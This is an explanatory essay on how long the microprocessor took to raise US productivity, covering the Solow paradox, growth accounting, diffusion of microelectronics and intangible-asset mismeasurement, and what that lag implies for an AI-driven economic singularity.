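# How long inventions take to transform economies: the microchip since 1971, and what its delay says about a singularity

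## What is being timed: invention, spread and effect

A microprocessor is a computer's central processor on a single chip, and Intel began selling the first commercial one in November 1971. American firms bought computers in great numbers over the next two decades, but economists found little sign of them in the country's output per hour of work until the mid-1990s. People now cite that delay in arguments about how fast any invention can change an economy, and about whether artificial intelligence could cause growth that keeps accelerating.

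US output per hour outside farming rose by 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Growth then slowed to 1.2% a year from 1973 to 1979, 1.4% from 1979 to 1990, and 1.5% in the first half of the 1990s. It climbed back to 2.5% only between 1995 and 2000. Output per hour doubles in 25 years at 2.8% a year and in 50 years at 1.4%.

According to Brynjolfsson's *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology* (1993), the computing power delivered to the US economy had grown more than a hundredfold since 1970. Almost everyone had expected productivity to improve markedly as a result, according to the National Research Council's *Organizational Linkages* (1994). In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age showed up everywhere except in the productivity figures.

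### Four events and the lags between them

How long the microchip took to matter depends on which events mark the start and the end. There are at least four to choose from: the invention, the first product on sale, wide use, and the first effect on the economy that statisticians can detect. The microchip, or integrated circuit (many electronic components made together on one piece of semiconductor), was invented in 1958–59. The microprocessor, a later and more complex microchip, went on sale in 1971. Productivity growth picked up around 1995. The lag is therefore about 37 years from the first microchip, 24 from the first microprocessor, or 43 from the mainframe computers used to predict the winner of the 1952 presidential election. All three figures are correct, so people can easily choose the one that suits their argument.

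Wide use is harder to date than the other three. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) applies the same rule to electricity and information technology, starting each era when the technology reaches a 1% share in the median industry. It measures that share by horsepower for electricity and by the capital stock for computers and software, which gives 1894 for electricity and 1971 for information technology. Thomas Edison had his light bulb in 1879 and a central power station running in New York by 1882, so the rule starts the electricity era more than a decade after the first sales of current. The computers that brought the share to 1% in 1971 can hardly have contained microprocessors, which went on sale only that November, so it is a coincidence that the rule and the microprocessor's launch give the same year.

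The measured delay can depend heavily on the starting point. The steam engine took about 140 years to bring a substantial rise in productivity growth if we count from the original invention, but about 85 if we count from James Watt's improved engine. In *Technological Breakthroughs and Productivity Growth*, Edquist and Henrekson (2006) found a long lag between invention and productivity growth for steam, electricity and computing.

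These are all productivity lags, the time from an invention to a visible rise in an economy's productivity growth. Much of the literature instead measures the adoption lag, the time until people first use a technology or until a stated share of them do. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them 45 years after invention on average, and adopted newer ones sooner. A World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, extended the analysis to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. Both averages include countries that received a technology long after the inventing country did, so neither measures how long an invention takes to raise productivity in the country where it was invented. Adoption also doesn't imply heavy use. The same working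 paper separately estimates intensity of use, which in developing economies is only about half the level in advanced ones.

### General-purpose technologies

Most inventions never show up in national statistics, and nobody expects them to. Economists expected computers to show up because they put them in the small class of general-purpose technologies, with steam and electric power. *General Purpose Technologies* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992), a working paper that became a journal article in 1995, defines such a technology by three traits: it spreads to most sectors, it keeps improving, and it makes further inventions easier in the sectors that use it.

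They saw one generic function behind each such technology. The steam engine and later the electric motor supplied continuous rotary motion, and electronic circuits supply binary logic. It was not obvious at first how widely either function would be used. Sewing did not look like a job for a rotating shaft, and few people would have thought of mixing fuel and air in a car engine as computing. Circuits spread in large part because they became cheap. Clock gears come in many different sizes, while one simple standard circuit can serve in a clock, a computer or a tape drive, so manufacturers could make it in huge volumes and lower its price. Circuits then displaced mechanical parts even in jobs where the circuits needed many more steps.

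The class has no sharp boundary. Jovanovic and Rousseau point out that most technologies have each of the three traits to some degree. By their measures, electricity was more pervasive than information technology, but information technology has improved more and done more to make new inventions easier.

It is the third trait that gives a reason to expect delay. Take a chip maker and a computer maker. The better the chip, the more the computer maker gains from an extra dollar of its own research; the better the computers, the more chips the chip maker sells, and the more it gains from improving them. If *z* stands for the quality of the chip, *T* for the user's own technical level and Π for the user's payoff, the assumption is that

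∂²Π / ∂*z* ∂*T* > 0

so each side's best level of spending rises with the other's. The trouble is that each side collects only part of what its research is worth, because some of the gain goes to the other. Each therefore spends less than would be best for the two together, and each cut gives the other side a reason to cut as well.

No price for chips gives both the chip maker and its users the right incentive to innovate. Selling chips at cost gives users the right incentive but leaves the chip maker nothing for its research, while a higher price gives the chip maker some reward but reduces the users' reward. Each new industry that buys chips also helps the others by enlarging the market that pays for better ones, but no single buyer takes that into account. Under some assumptions about how the gains are divided, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg prove that both sides end up with worse technology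 than the best arrangement would give, and that fewer industries adopt chips.

In a second version of the model, which adds time, the two sides take turns and each must guess what the other will bring out next. Designers of personal computers in 1991 knew roughly when Intel's next processor was due and how fast it would be, so they could start work early, but some of the design had to wait until they had the chip. The worse the forecasts, the lower the level of technology at which both sides settle, a result the paper describes as "too little, too late". At the extreme, each side plans as though the other will not improve its technology.

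The model is a suggestive but rather loose explanation of lags. It compares a market with an ideal planner, so a technology can fall short in the model and still transform an economy quickly by any ordinary standard. It does not specify how many years the delay lasts. The paper sets out an equation that one could in principle test on research spending, but does not estimate it. The model does imply that the delay depends on arrangements people can change. A large buyer willing to pay for parts that do not yet exist, as the US Defense Department was in the early decades of microelectronics, can get both sides started.

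### How economists measure an effect

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity is output relative to all measured inputs, labour and capital together. If a firm buys every worker a second machine, its labour productivity will probably rise, but its total factor productivity will rise only if output grows by more than the extra capital accounts for.

Growth accounting connects the two by splitting the growth of output into a contribution from each input and a remainder:

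growth of output = sum of (income share × growth) over all inputs + growth of total factor productivity

An input's contribution is thus its share of the economy's income multiplied by its own growth rate. The income share is the weight because, in a competitive market, each unit of an input earns what the last unit adds to output. Oliner and Sichel (1994), in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, note that the method also assumes that doubling every input doubles output and that nobody's use of an input benefits or harms others.

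An invented economy shows what the weights do.

| Source of growth | Share of income | Growth per year | Contribution (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 70% | 1% | 0.70 |
| Buildings and other equipment | 29% | 2% | 0.58 |
| Computers | 1% | 20% | 0.20 |
| Total factor productivity (remainder) | – | – | 1.52 |
| Output | – | – | 3.00 |

The stock of computers grows twenty times as fast as the labour force but contributes less than a third as much to output growth. If firms had added no computers, output would have grown by 2.8% instead of 3%, a difference too small to notice among ordinary year-to-year changes. If computers' share of income reached 5%, the same 20% growth in their stock would add a full percentage point to output growth.

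The actual figures for the United States were similar. Between 1970 and 1993 the country's stock of computers grew by roughly 18% to 37% a year, depending on the period, but in 1993 it still made up only 2% of the value of business equipment and structures. Oliner and Sichel calculated that computer hardware added 0.16 of a percentage point a year to output growth between 1970 and 1992; software and the staff who ran the machines might have doubled that. They judged the puzzle "more apparent than real".

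Brynjolfsson had done a rougher calculation using a wider definition of information technology. The whole stock was worth about 10% of gross national product. If it earned 20% a year, national product would be 2% higher than without it. Spread over the some thirty years it took to build the stock, that is about 0.06% a year. Any return between minus 20% and plus 40% would have changed annual growth by no more than about a tenth of a point, so nobody could have used the national statistics of that period to distinguish a very bad investment from a very good one.

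This arithmetic assumes that there are no spillovers, on which Bresnahan and Trajtenberg based their whole case. If better chips make a carmaker's research more productive, any gain beyond what the carmaker's own inputs explain is counted in the remainder and not credited to chips. Computers may therefore have contributed more than their small entry suggests. But output per hour as a whole grew slowly in the 1970s and 1980s, so any hidden gains were also small, missed by the statisticians, or outweighed by whatever else was slowing growth.

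### Two meanings of "singularity"

The word "singularity" has two meanings, which refer to different stages in the path from invention to effect. The older one is the intelligence explosion. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could do the same again. The philosopher David Chalmers uses the word in this sense in *The Singularity*. So does Vernor Vinge in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which treats superhuman intellect as the essential feature. Without it, Vinge expected a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb.

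An economic singularity is growth in output that keeps accelerating instead of settling at a steady rate. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, dates it from when growth passes 20% a year, a rate that doubles an economy in under four years. This threshold is a convention. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* cites annual growth of 20% to 30% in world output, roughly ten times the present rate, as a definition of transformative AI. A small country that strikes oil can pass 20% for a year without a singularity, so the threshold works better as a warning sign than as a definition.

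An intelligence explosion and an economic singularity could each happen without the other, at least for a time. Machines might improve the design of machines inside a few laboratories while national output barely changed. And in the model Nordhaus uses, growth can keep accelerating if cheap computing replaces labour and other inputs easily enough, whether or not any machine is cleverer than a person. A history of long waits between invention and effect bears far more directly on an economic singularity, which is by definition an effect, than on an intelligence explosion, which would begin with inventions.

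An economist in 1976, five years after the first microprocessor went on sale, would have seen output per hour growing at less than half its post-war rate. She would have seen much the same figures whether the chip was going to lift productivity twenty years later or never, so they could hardly have helped her decide which to expect. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, found that steam, electricity and computing all had large effects on productivity after a lag, which gives some reason to expect the same of a new invention. But those three are cited because they succeeded, and there were plenty of other inventions whose effects were small at first and stayed small. What can an observer infer from small measured effects a few years after a breakthrough?

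## The microprocessor of 1971 and how it spread through business

Before an invention can change an economy, firms have to buy it and find uses for it. Firms seem to have taken up the microprocessor quickly but used it sparingly at first. In 1971 only one model was on the open market. By 1983 almost half of British factories with 20 or more workers were using microelectronics (chips and the equipment that contains them) or planning to, but most of those factories were using very little. American industry's stock of computers was still growing at an increasing pace in the mid-1990s.

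### The Intel 4004

The first microprocessor on sale began as an order for calculator parts. In 1969 the Nippon Calculating Machine Corporation asked Intel to design a set of custom chips for its Busicom 141-PF printing calculator. Intel was a year old and mainly interested in memory chips. The original plan was for twelve chips according to Intel (2021), or eight according to *Chip Hall of Fame* (Cass, 2018). Ted Hoff, who ran Intel's applications department, worried that the company would struggle to make so many, especially as each would need many pins to connect it to the others. He proposed four: one to hold the program, one to hold data, one to connect the keyboard and printer, and one, the 4004, to do the processing.

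Intel then left the project alone for months, because nobody there could turn Hoff's specifications into a working circuit design. Federico Faggin, who could do this, joined in April 1970 and found he had less than six months to design all four chips. Busicom had a complete set of working chips in March 1971. The 4004 held 2,300 transistors, which made it one of the densest chips anyone had produced, according to *Who Invented the Microprocessor?* (Laws, 2018).

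A custom circuit does only what its wiring allows, so a new product needs a new circuit. The 4004 took its instructions from a separate chip that held the program. With a different program, the same processor could run a computer terminal, a piece of factory equipment or a measuring instrument. Intel could therefore spread the cost of one design over many customers, including those too small to pay for their own chip. Faggin recalled that by 1970 it was clear designers would switch from hardware to software, but he said he was surprised by how quickly industry took up microprocessors.

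Busicom could have kept the 4004 off the market because it had commissioned the chip set and held exclusive rights to it. Intel offered Busicom a lower price in return for permission to sell the chips for anything except calculators, and Busicom agreed. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on November 15th* dates the first advertisement, in the trade journal *Electronic News*, to 15 November 1971. Sales of the chip set were modest.

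### Why economists start the clock in 1971

Several other designs have a claim to be the first microprocessor. Lee Boysel had working samples of a processor chip called the AL1 in April 1969, but a catalogue entry from Trinity College Dublin notes that it was available only within his company. The same entry lists a set of chips for the US Navy's F-14 fighter, which worked in 1970 and stayed secret until 1998, and a Texas Instruments chip from the summer of 1971 that never got past a prototype. Laws thinks which came first depends on how one defines "microprocessor", and that most historians regard it as an idea whose time had come. The dispute hardly matters for measuring an economic lag, because the earliest claim moves the date by two and a half years and other manufacturers could not have bought any of these chips in 1971.

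The choice between the microprocessor and the inventions before and after it matters much more.

| Starting event | Date | Years until productivity growth picked up in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| First transistor, the basic component of every chip | 1947 | 48 |
| First integrated circuit | 1958–59 | 36–37 |
| First microprocessor on sale | 1971 | 24 |
| First affordable personal computers | mid-1980s | about 10 |

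Jovanovic and Rousseau choose 1971 partly because the 4004 was the ancestor of the chip in the personal computer. They also wanted an objective measure, and their 1% rule gives the same year. The rule is less objective than it looks because they valued computers at 1996 prices. Computers were so cheap by then that an expensive machine from 1965 counts for very little. At the prices firms paid at the time, computers would probably have reached 1% of the median industry's capital some years earlier, and the lag would be longer.

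Starting in 1971 also leaves out earlier business computing. By 1975 computers and software already made up more than 5% of the capital stock in six of the 62 American industries that Jovanovic and Rousseau studied, and few of those computers can have contained a microprocessor. The 24-year lag is reasonable for cheap computing, but measuring the lag for computers in general requires an earlier starting date.

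Carlota Perez, an economist who studies how technologies spread, gives the same chip a much larger role, as the start of the latest of five revolutions in the industrial age (*Technological revolutions and techno-economic paradigms*, 2009). Each revolution starts with a "big-bang": Richard Arkwright's cotton mill in 1771, the *Rocket* locomotive in 1829, Andrew Carnegie's steel plant in 1875, the Model T Ford in 1908 and Intel's microprocessor in 1971. Each also depends on an input that is cheap and getting cheaper, seems inexhaustible, and can be used by almost every industry. That input was coal after 1829 and oil after 1908, and it has been chips since 1971.

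In this scheme, a revolution brings decades of upheaval before it reaches a golden age, when its benefits spread through the whole economy. *A Sustainable Golden Age Could Lie Ahead* (Perez, 2021) dates earlier golden ages from 1851, about 1900 and the end of the Second World War, which are 22, about 25 and 37 years after Perez's starting dates for those revolutions. Writing fifty years after the 4004, Perez said the digital revolution had not yet reached its golden age. On this account, the microchip's lag did not end when productivity growth revived in 1995.

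Perez's theory is hard to test. She does not tie a golden age to any particular rate of growth, and she thinks one arrives only if governments adopt the right policies. She blames the present delay partly on governments that rescued the financial system after the 2008 crisis without reforming it. A golden age that comes late, or never, can therefore be attributed to bad policy rather than treated as evidence against the theory.

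Perez (2024), in *What Is AI's Place in History?*, treats AI as a development within the revolution that began in 1971, which she thinks is only midway through its spread. She compares AI to plastics, which arrived midway through the age of mass production. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, considers it more likely that AI is a separate general-purpose technology, comparable to steam or electricity. If Perez is right, the effects of AI could come fairly soon, because firms have already spent fifty years on much of the groundwork. If AI is a separate technology, as Kishtainy suggests, it may be at the start of its own delay.

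### From calculators to factories

Most early buyers of microprocessors were manufacturers who built them into other products. Perez lists calculators, games and control instruments as the first uses, followed by small computers and personal computers, then software, telecommunications and the internet. Chipmakers also began to combine a processor, its memory and its connections on one chip, called a microcontroller, which manufacturers used in car engines, toys and household appliances. By 1987 a car might have four on-board computers controlling functions such as fuel injection.

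The best early figures on factories come from Britain, where the government was paying firms to try the technology. Hansard (1979), the official record of Parliament, reports estimated take-up of 5% from a study commissioned in 1977 and just under 20% from a survey two years later, but warns that the two are not strictly comparable. Jim Northcott and his colleagues at the Policy Studies Institute, a British research body, then surveyed about 1,200 factories every two years. They found that 30% were using microelectronics or planning to in 1981, and 47% in 1983, according to Hansard (1984). In 1986 a minister told Parliament that 47% of factories "used" microelectronics, without mentioning that the figure included factories that were only planning to (Hansard, 1986).

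Even without that slip, the figures are a poor guide to how much microelectronics a factory used, because a single application was enough for it to count as a user. For *The Diffusion of Microelectronics through New Zealand Manufacturing*, Bowie and Bollard (1987) put Northcott's questions to 387 factories in New Zealand. They point out that a toaster with an electronic control counts as a product application just as a microwave oven does, although the toaster may be otherwise unchanged. They also collected the European results on how factories used their chips.

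| Use in production, as a share of factories with any such use | Britain, 1983 | West Germany, 1983 | France, 1983 | New Zealand, 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of individual machines | 68% | 70% | 57% | 78% |
| Central control of groups of machines | 14% | 42% | 21% | 24% |
| Computer-controlled machine tools | 29% | 44% | 38% | 20% |
| Computer-aided design | 17% | 29% | 25% | 31% |
| Robots | 5% | 8% | 12% | 3% |

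A typical British user in 1983 had put electronic controls on some of its machines and left the rest of the factory as it was. Only one in seven users controlled groups of machines from a central point, which is closer to what people meant by a microchip revolution. A national figure of 47% is therefore compatible with a very small effect on output.

Of the New Zealand factories using microelectronics in production in 1986, 75% had started in 1981 or later, at least nine years after the 4004 went on sale, and 4% had started before 1975. Among factories with 200 or more workers, 86% used microelectronics in production, compared with 17% of those with fewer than 20. Large factories have more processes where a chip could be used, and more money and engineers to introduce it.

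Technical development explains little of the delay. Northcott's 1981 survey suggested that a factory usually needed about a year to get chips working in its production process for the first time, and about two years to bring out a product containing one. Finding people who understood the technology was harder. In a later survey by the same institute, 45% of British workplaces that had introduced the technology mentioned a lack of qualified staff as a problem, while only 7% named opposition from workers or unions as a main obstacle (The Press, *Technology accepted by British, says survey*, 1985).

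### Why computers spread more slowly than electricity

The United States has a longer record. Jovanovic and Rousseau measured computers and software as a share of firms' capital stock from 1960 onwards and compared the curve with the one for electric power in manufacturing. New technologies tend to spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then faster and faster, then slowly again. Electricity's spread had stopped accelerating by about 1905, 11 years after the starting date they chose, 1894. The spread of computers kept accelerating until about 1997, 26 years after their starting date of 1971. Electricity also reached every industry at much the same time, whereas some industries had few computers until after 1985.

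They concluded that computers were spreading more slowly and that much of their effect was still to come. They expected faster growth in the first half of the twenty-first century than in the 1950s and 1960s. The economist Robert Gordon disagreed, arguing that computers were a lesser invention than electricity.

The comparison is weaker than it seems because electricity's share is a share of horsepower, which could reach 100%, while computers' share is a share of all capital, including the buildings that house them. Jovanovic and Rousseau therefore compare the shapes of the curves rather than their heights, but using 1996 prices affects the shape too. It reduces the measured value of early computers, so the curve stays low for longer and rises more steeply at the end. In homes, where they counted households instead, personal computers spread about as fast as electricity had.

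Still, one would have expected computers to spread much faster than electricity, because their price fell much further. Relative to other consumer prices, electricity became about ten times cheaper over the twentieth century, a fall of roughly 2% a year, and computers of a given quality became about 10,000 times cheaper in the four decades after 1960, a fall of roughly 21% a year. The price of a kilowatt-hour leaves out improvements in electric motors, but no plausible correction for them would close the gap.

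Jovanovic and Rousseau suggest that the falling price may itself have slowed the spread, because it paid firms to wait for cheaper machines. Suppose a machine costs *P*, the interest rate is *r*, and the price falls by a fraction *d* each year. A firm that waits a year saves roughly (*r* + *d*) × *P*, the interest on its money plus the fall in the price. It gives up *b*, the benefit of a year's use. It should therefore buy once

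*b* ≥ (*r* + *d*) × *P*

Take an invented machine that costs $10,000 and never wears out, with interest at 5%.

| Yearly benefit to the firm | Wait if the price falls 2% a year | Wait if the price falls 21% a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | none | about 4 years |
| $100 | about 96 years | about 14 years |

When prices are falling fast, the firm with a lot to gain delays buying by only a few years, while the firm with little to gain buys eight decades sooner than it otherwise would. Waiting for lower prices may well explain why some keen buyers put off their purchases in the 1970s, but it doesn't convincingly explain why computers as a whole spread slowly. Computers may have started out much further from being worth their price, in which case most firms didn't buy because the machines cost too much, rather than because they were holding out for a bargain.

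Waiting could do more damage if it slowed the fall in prices. In *Moore's Law and Learning-By-Doing*, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2002) model manufacturers as getting better at making computers by making them, so each firm that delays its purchase also delays the improvement that everyone else is waiting for. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described a similar problem between chip makers and their customers.

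Jovanovic and Rousseau's other explanations concern what a buyer had to do besides pay. Getting electricity to homes mostly meant running wires to them, which was difficult in rural areas. With personal computers, the main barrier was probably the difficulty of learning to use them. Firms may have faced a similar barrier. New companies usually take up a technology more easily than old ones because they have no old equipment or habits to give up. Newly listed companies accounted for an unusually large part of investment in the early years of electricity, but not in the early years of the microprocessor. Jovanovic and Rousseau suggest that adapting to computers was expensive for new and old firms alike until the machines became cheap enough.

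Investors in computer-heavy industries waited a long time for a return. Jovanovic and Rousseau compared the share prices of American companies according to how computer-heavy their industries had become by 2001. Among newly listed companies, those in the most computer-heavy industries did worse than the rest between 1970 and 1975, and were still behind in 1980. They came out ahead only when the comparison ran to 1995, and that lead was not statistically significant. The sample had by then shrunk from 2,218 companies to 843, because it includes only companies still on the market, so the result may overstate how well the computer-heavy industries did if more of their weak companies had failed.

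## Why computers took so long to raise productivity

Solow made his remark about computers in the *New York Times Book Review* in July 1987, nearly sixteen years after the 4004 went on sale. Economists named the puzzle the Solow paradox, and it quickly became the leading one in their field, according to *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000). They offered four main explanations: computers were still too small a part of the economy to matter, statisticians were missing some of the output, firms had to reorganise before computers could pay off, and people had expected too much of the technology. More than one of these can be true. The small size of the computer stock best explains why computers did so little before 1995, but it can't explain why productivity growth had already fallen so far.

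### Growth from 1947 to 2019

After 22 slow years, growth in output per hour recovered for about a decade from 1995 and then fell again.

| Period | Growth in US output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1947–73 | 2.8% |
| 1973–79 | 1.2% |
| 1979–90 | 1.4% |
| 1990–95 | 1.5% |
| 1995–2000 | 2.5% |
| 2000–05 | 3.0% |
| 2005–08 | 1.7% |
| 2007–19 | 1.4% |

Every row except the last comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics table used for the earlier figures. The last row comes from the bureau's *Nonfarm business sector labor productivity grew 1.9 percent in 2019*, which gives an average of 2.1% for 1947 to 2019.

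The fall in productivity growth after 1973 needs a separate explanation. The economist Edward Denison estimated that US total factor productivity grew by 1.66% a year from 1948 to 1973 but by only 0.08% a year from 1973 to 1982, according to Reed College's teaching note *Case of the Day*. Angus Maddison's estimates, also in the note, show that total factor productivity growth slowed in other countries too. Between 1950–73 and 1973–87, it fell from 1.79% to 0.61% a year in France, from 2.14% to 0.50% in Germany and from 1.20% to 0.23% in Japan.

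Some economists blamed computers for the fall in productivity growth, arguing that firms took a long time to learn how to use them. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, call this view controversial. American firms had few computers in 1973, so learning to use them probably doesn't explain why growth slowed so much in so many countries at once. The jump in oil prices that year is a more plausible cause. Whatever the cause, computers would have had to contribute a great deal to offset a fall of that size.

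### Too few computers to matter

Daniel Sichel, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, argued in 1997 that computers could not have contributed nearly that much. David reports his figures. Between 1987 and 1993 the country's stock of computer hardware grew by about 17% a year and its stock of software by about 15%, after allowing for improvements in quality. Hardware earned about 0.9% of national income and software about 0.7%. Multiplying each share by its growth rate, as growth accounting does, gives

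0.9% × 17% + 0.7% × 15% = 0.153% + 0.105% ≈ 0.26%

Computers and software added about a quarter of a percentage point a year to output growth. Output per hour was growing about 1.4 points a year more slowly than before 1973, so computers would have had to add more than five times as much to make up the difference.

Nobody can observe what a firm's computers earn, so economists estimate what they would have to earn to be worth buying. For 1997, Oliner and Sichel put the net return on business equipment and buildings at about 4% a year. A personal computer lost about 30% of its value each year to depreciation and another 34% because computer prices were falling. It therefore had to bring in 68% of its value each year to be as good an investment as a lathe or a warehouse. This is why hardware earned more than other capital of the same value, though its share of national income was small.

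Oliner and Sichel then applied the same method to the late 1990s.

| Period | Hardware's share of income | Growth of the hardware stock, per year | Contribution to output growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–90 | 1.0% | 31.4% | 0.28 |
| 1991–95 | 1.4% | 17.5% | 0.24 |
| 1996–99 | 1.8% | 36.0% | 0.62 |

Hardware's contribution more than doubled after 1995 because its share of income had risen and firms were adding to their stock twice as fast. The share had taken a long time to rise, even though the stock was growing rapidly, because falling prices offset most of that growth. A firm could double its computing power without having more money tied up in computers.

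The calculation explains why computers contributed little before 1995 and more afterwards, which makes it more convincing than an explanation of the delay alone. But David objected that it does not explain the collapse in total factor productivity growth. It also leaves out spillovers. If there were none, David argued, we would still need to explain why a general-purpose technology brought no wider gains.

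The method also assumes that firms earned a normal return on their computers, so it would have attributed the same quarter of a point to computers even if half of them had sat unused.

### Output that statisticians missed

Statisticians missed some of the benefits of new technology. To measure real output, they divide what people spend by a price index. If the index misses an improvement in quality or a fall in price, measured inflation is too high and measured output is too low. Video recorders and mobile phones entered the US consumer price index a decade or so after they went on sale, by which time their prices had fallen by about 80%, as Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) recount in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* In the 1990s the Boskin Commission, which reviewed the index, estimated that missed improvements in new goods were worth at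 least 0.5% a year.

An error of that kind can explain a slowdown only if it grows. If statisticians understated growth by half a point both before and after 1973, the true slowdown was just as large as the measured one. The economist Zvi Griliches found that the post-1973 slowdown was mostly in industries whose output is hard to measure. A growing error would produce that pattern, but so would a real slowdown in those industries.

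Part of the paradox disappeared when statisticians revised their figures. David reported, using data published in 1998, that output per hour grew by only 0.83% a year between 1988 and 1996. The Bureau's later figures show growth of 1.5% a year for 1990–95. The periods differ slightly, but most of the gap probably comes from revisions, including one in October 1999, when the government began counting software as an investment. Even after the revisions, growth was only about half its rate before 1973.

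When productivity growth slowed after 2004, people again suspected mismeasurement, because smartphones and free internet searches were spreading at the same time. Byrne and colleagues tested this by correcting the official figures for everything they could quantify, including computer prices, software, faster internet access and online shopping. The corrections raised growth after 2004, but they raised it more in 1995–2004, when the United States made more of its own computer hardware. The slowdown in output per hour therefore became slightly larger.

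They left most of the value of free services out of the calculation. They argued that people mainly spend time on Facebook rather than money, as they do when watching television or playing football with their children. Such activities may benefit people without adding to the output of the market economy, which is all that productivity statistics are meant to measure. They accepted that the statistics might therefore have become a poorer guide to people's welfare.

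Another possible explanation is that the economy was shifting towards services, where productivity is hard to measure and appears to grow slowly. Byrne and colleagues found that poorly measured industries' share of the economy rose by about 10 percentage points between 1987 and 2013. Total factor productivity hardly grew in these industries, while it grew by about 2% a year in well-measured ones. The shift should therefore have lowered overall annual growth by about 0.2 percentage points (10% of 2%) by the end of the period. The actual effect was even smaller, because the faster-growing industries within each group increased their share.

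### Firms had to reorganise first

David thought the delay was real and happened mainly because computers required so many other changes. Firms needed new equipment, skills and forms of organisation, and he expected this transition to take decades, as he thought it had with electricity. Meanwhile, old assets would lose value and some spending would go on failed experiments. His argument could explain a long delay, but national statistics can't confirm it because they don't record how much firms have reorganised.

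Brynjolfsson and his colleague Lorin Hitt looked at individual firms instead. Their earlier study, *Is Information Systems Spending Productive?*, used data on 367 firms from 1987 to 1991 to estimate how much more a firm produced if it had more computers. They estimated a gross return of over 50% a year, so a dollar's worth of computers added more than 50 cents a year to output. They could rule out with 95% confidence that computers added nothing. They concluded that the paradox, if there had ever been one, had disappeared by 1991.

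This was good evidence that large numbers of computers were not sitting unused, but weaker evidence that they were a bargain, because a machine that loses value so quickly needs a very high gross return just to match other investments. Oliner and Sichel estimated that a personal computer needed a gross return of 68% in 1997, although prices were falling unusually fast then and the figure for 1987–91 was probably lower. The result is also consistent with slow national growth, because computers were still a small part of the economy.

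Brynjolfsson and Hitt's later study, *Computing Productivity* (2003), examined 527 large American firms between 1987 and 1994. It compared the growth of each firm's computer stock with the growth of its output and productivity, first from one year to the next and then over longer periods. Computers contributed about as much as an ordinary investment would over one year, but up to five times as much over five to seven years.

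Brynjolfsson and Hitt inferred that firms were making large, slow investments alongside the computers, mainly in how they organised their work. A firm might buy computers in 1988 and spend the next five years changing who handles orders and who decides what to stock. Comparing its productivity in 1988 and 1989 would show only the effect of the computers, while comparing 1988 with 1994 would also show the effect of the reorganisation. The larger return therefore comes from computers and reorganisation together, and a firm that bought only the computers should not expect to get it.

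Other things could produce the same pattern. Firms' records of their computers contain mistakes, which obscure small yearly changes more than large changes over several years, so the one-year estimates could be too low. Firms that are growing for some other reason may also buy more computers. Reorganisation is still the most natural explanation for a difference as large as fivefold, but these problems may account for part of it.

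If a large firm took five to seven years to get the full benefit of its computers, reorganisation explains only part of a 24-year lag. The benefits may have taken longer, since seven years was the longest period the data allowed. But many firms did not buy computers in quantity until the 1980s, and the lag was probably long mainly because firms started late and then needed several more years to adapt.

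Michael Kiley, another economist at the Federal Reserve Board, estimated how much the disruption from installing computers might have affected growth. He assumed that new machines interrupt a firm's normal work, and that faster investment interrupts it more. On that assumption, computer hardware reduced output growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year from 1974 to 1998, and would add about half a point a year once the investment boom ended. Oliner and Sichel doubted this because the model implies that the cost of training and support falls sharply after the boom, whereas even old computer systems need constant attention. Kiley's estimate also depends heavily on how much output is lost to disruption, which he assumed rather than measured.

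### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can also cause mismeasurement. When a firm redesigns its work around computers, employees spend some of their time creating things of lasting value, such as better procedures and trained staff. Economists call these intangible assets, and national accounts leave many of them out. According to Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, measured productivity growth is therefore too low while firms are building the assets and too high later, when they are using them. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

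A hypothetical firm has 100 workers, who each produce $100,000 worth of goods a year. In years 1 and 2, it moves ten of them to redesigning how it handles orders. In each of those two years, the ten create an asset worth $1 million, which adds $200,000 a year to sales from the next year on. The workers are exactly as efficient as before, and the assets never wear out.

| Year | Sales | Uncounted investment | Uncounted asset at start of year | Measured productivity | True total factor productivity |
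|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.0m | – | – | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | $9.0m | $1.0m | – | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | $9.2m | $1.0m | $1.0m | 92 | 100 |
| 3 | $10.4m | – | $2.0m | 104 | 100 |

A statistician who sees only sales and workers would report that productivity fell 10% in year 1 and rose 13% in year 3, but neither change was real. In year 1 the firm produced as much as ever, but a tenth of its output was new procedures rather than goods. In year 3 all its workers were making goods again, and the extra $0.4 million was the return on a $2 million asset.

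The general rule is that the error in measured growth equals, approximately,

(*r* × Δ*N* − Δ*I*) / *Y*

where *N* is the uncounted asset at the start of the year, *r* its yearly return, *I* the uncounted investment and *Y* the previous year's counted output. The symbol Δ means the change since the year before. In year 1 the formula gives (0 − 1) / 10, or −10%. In year 3 it gives (0.2 + 1) / 9.2, or 13%.

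Uncounted investment reduces measured growth only while it is increasing. If the firm in the example kept ten workers on redesign permanently, its measured productivity would fall once and then grow slightly faster than its true productivity. Uncounted reorganising could therefore have held down US growth through the 1970s and 1980s only if firms put more effort into it each year. That is possible, since their spending on computers was rising quickly, but it is a stronger claim than saying that they had a lot of reorganising to do.

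Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that US total factor productivity was 15.9% higher than the official level by the end of 2017, after adjusting for the intangible assets that go with computer hardware and software. In the invented firm, true productivity is above measured productivity only in years 1 and 2, while the workers are still building the asset. So by this estimate, American firms in 2017 were still building assets that the statistics did not count.

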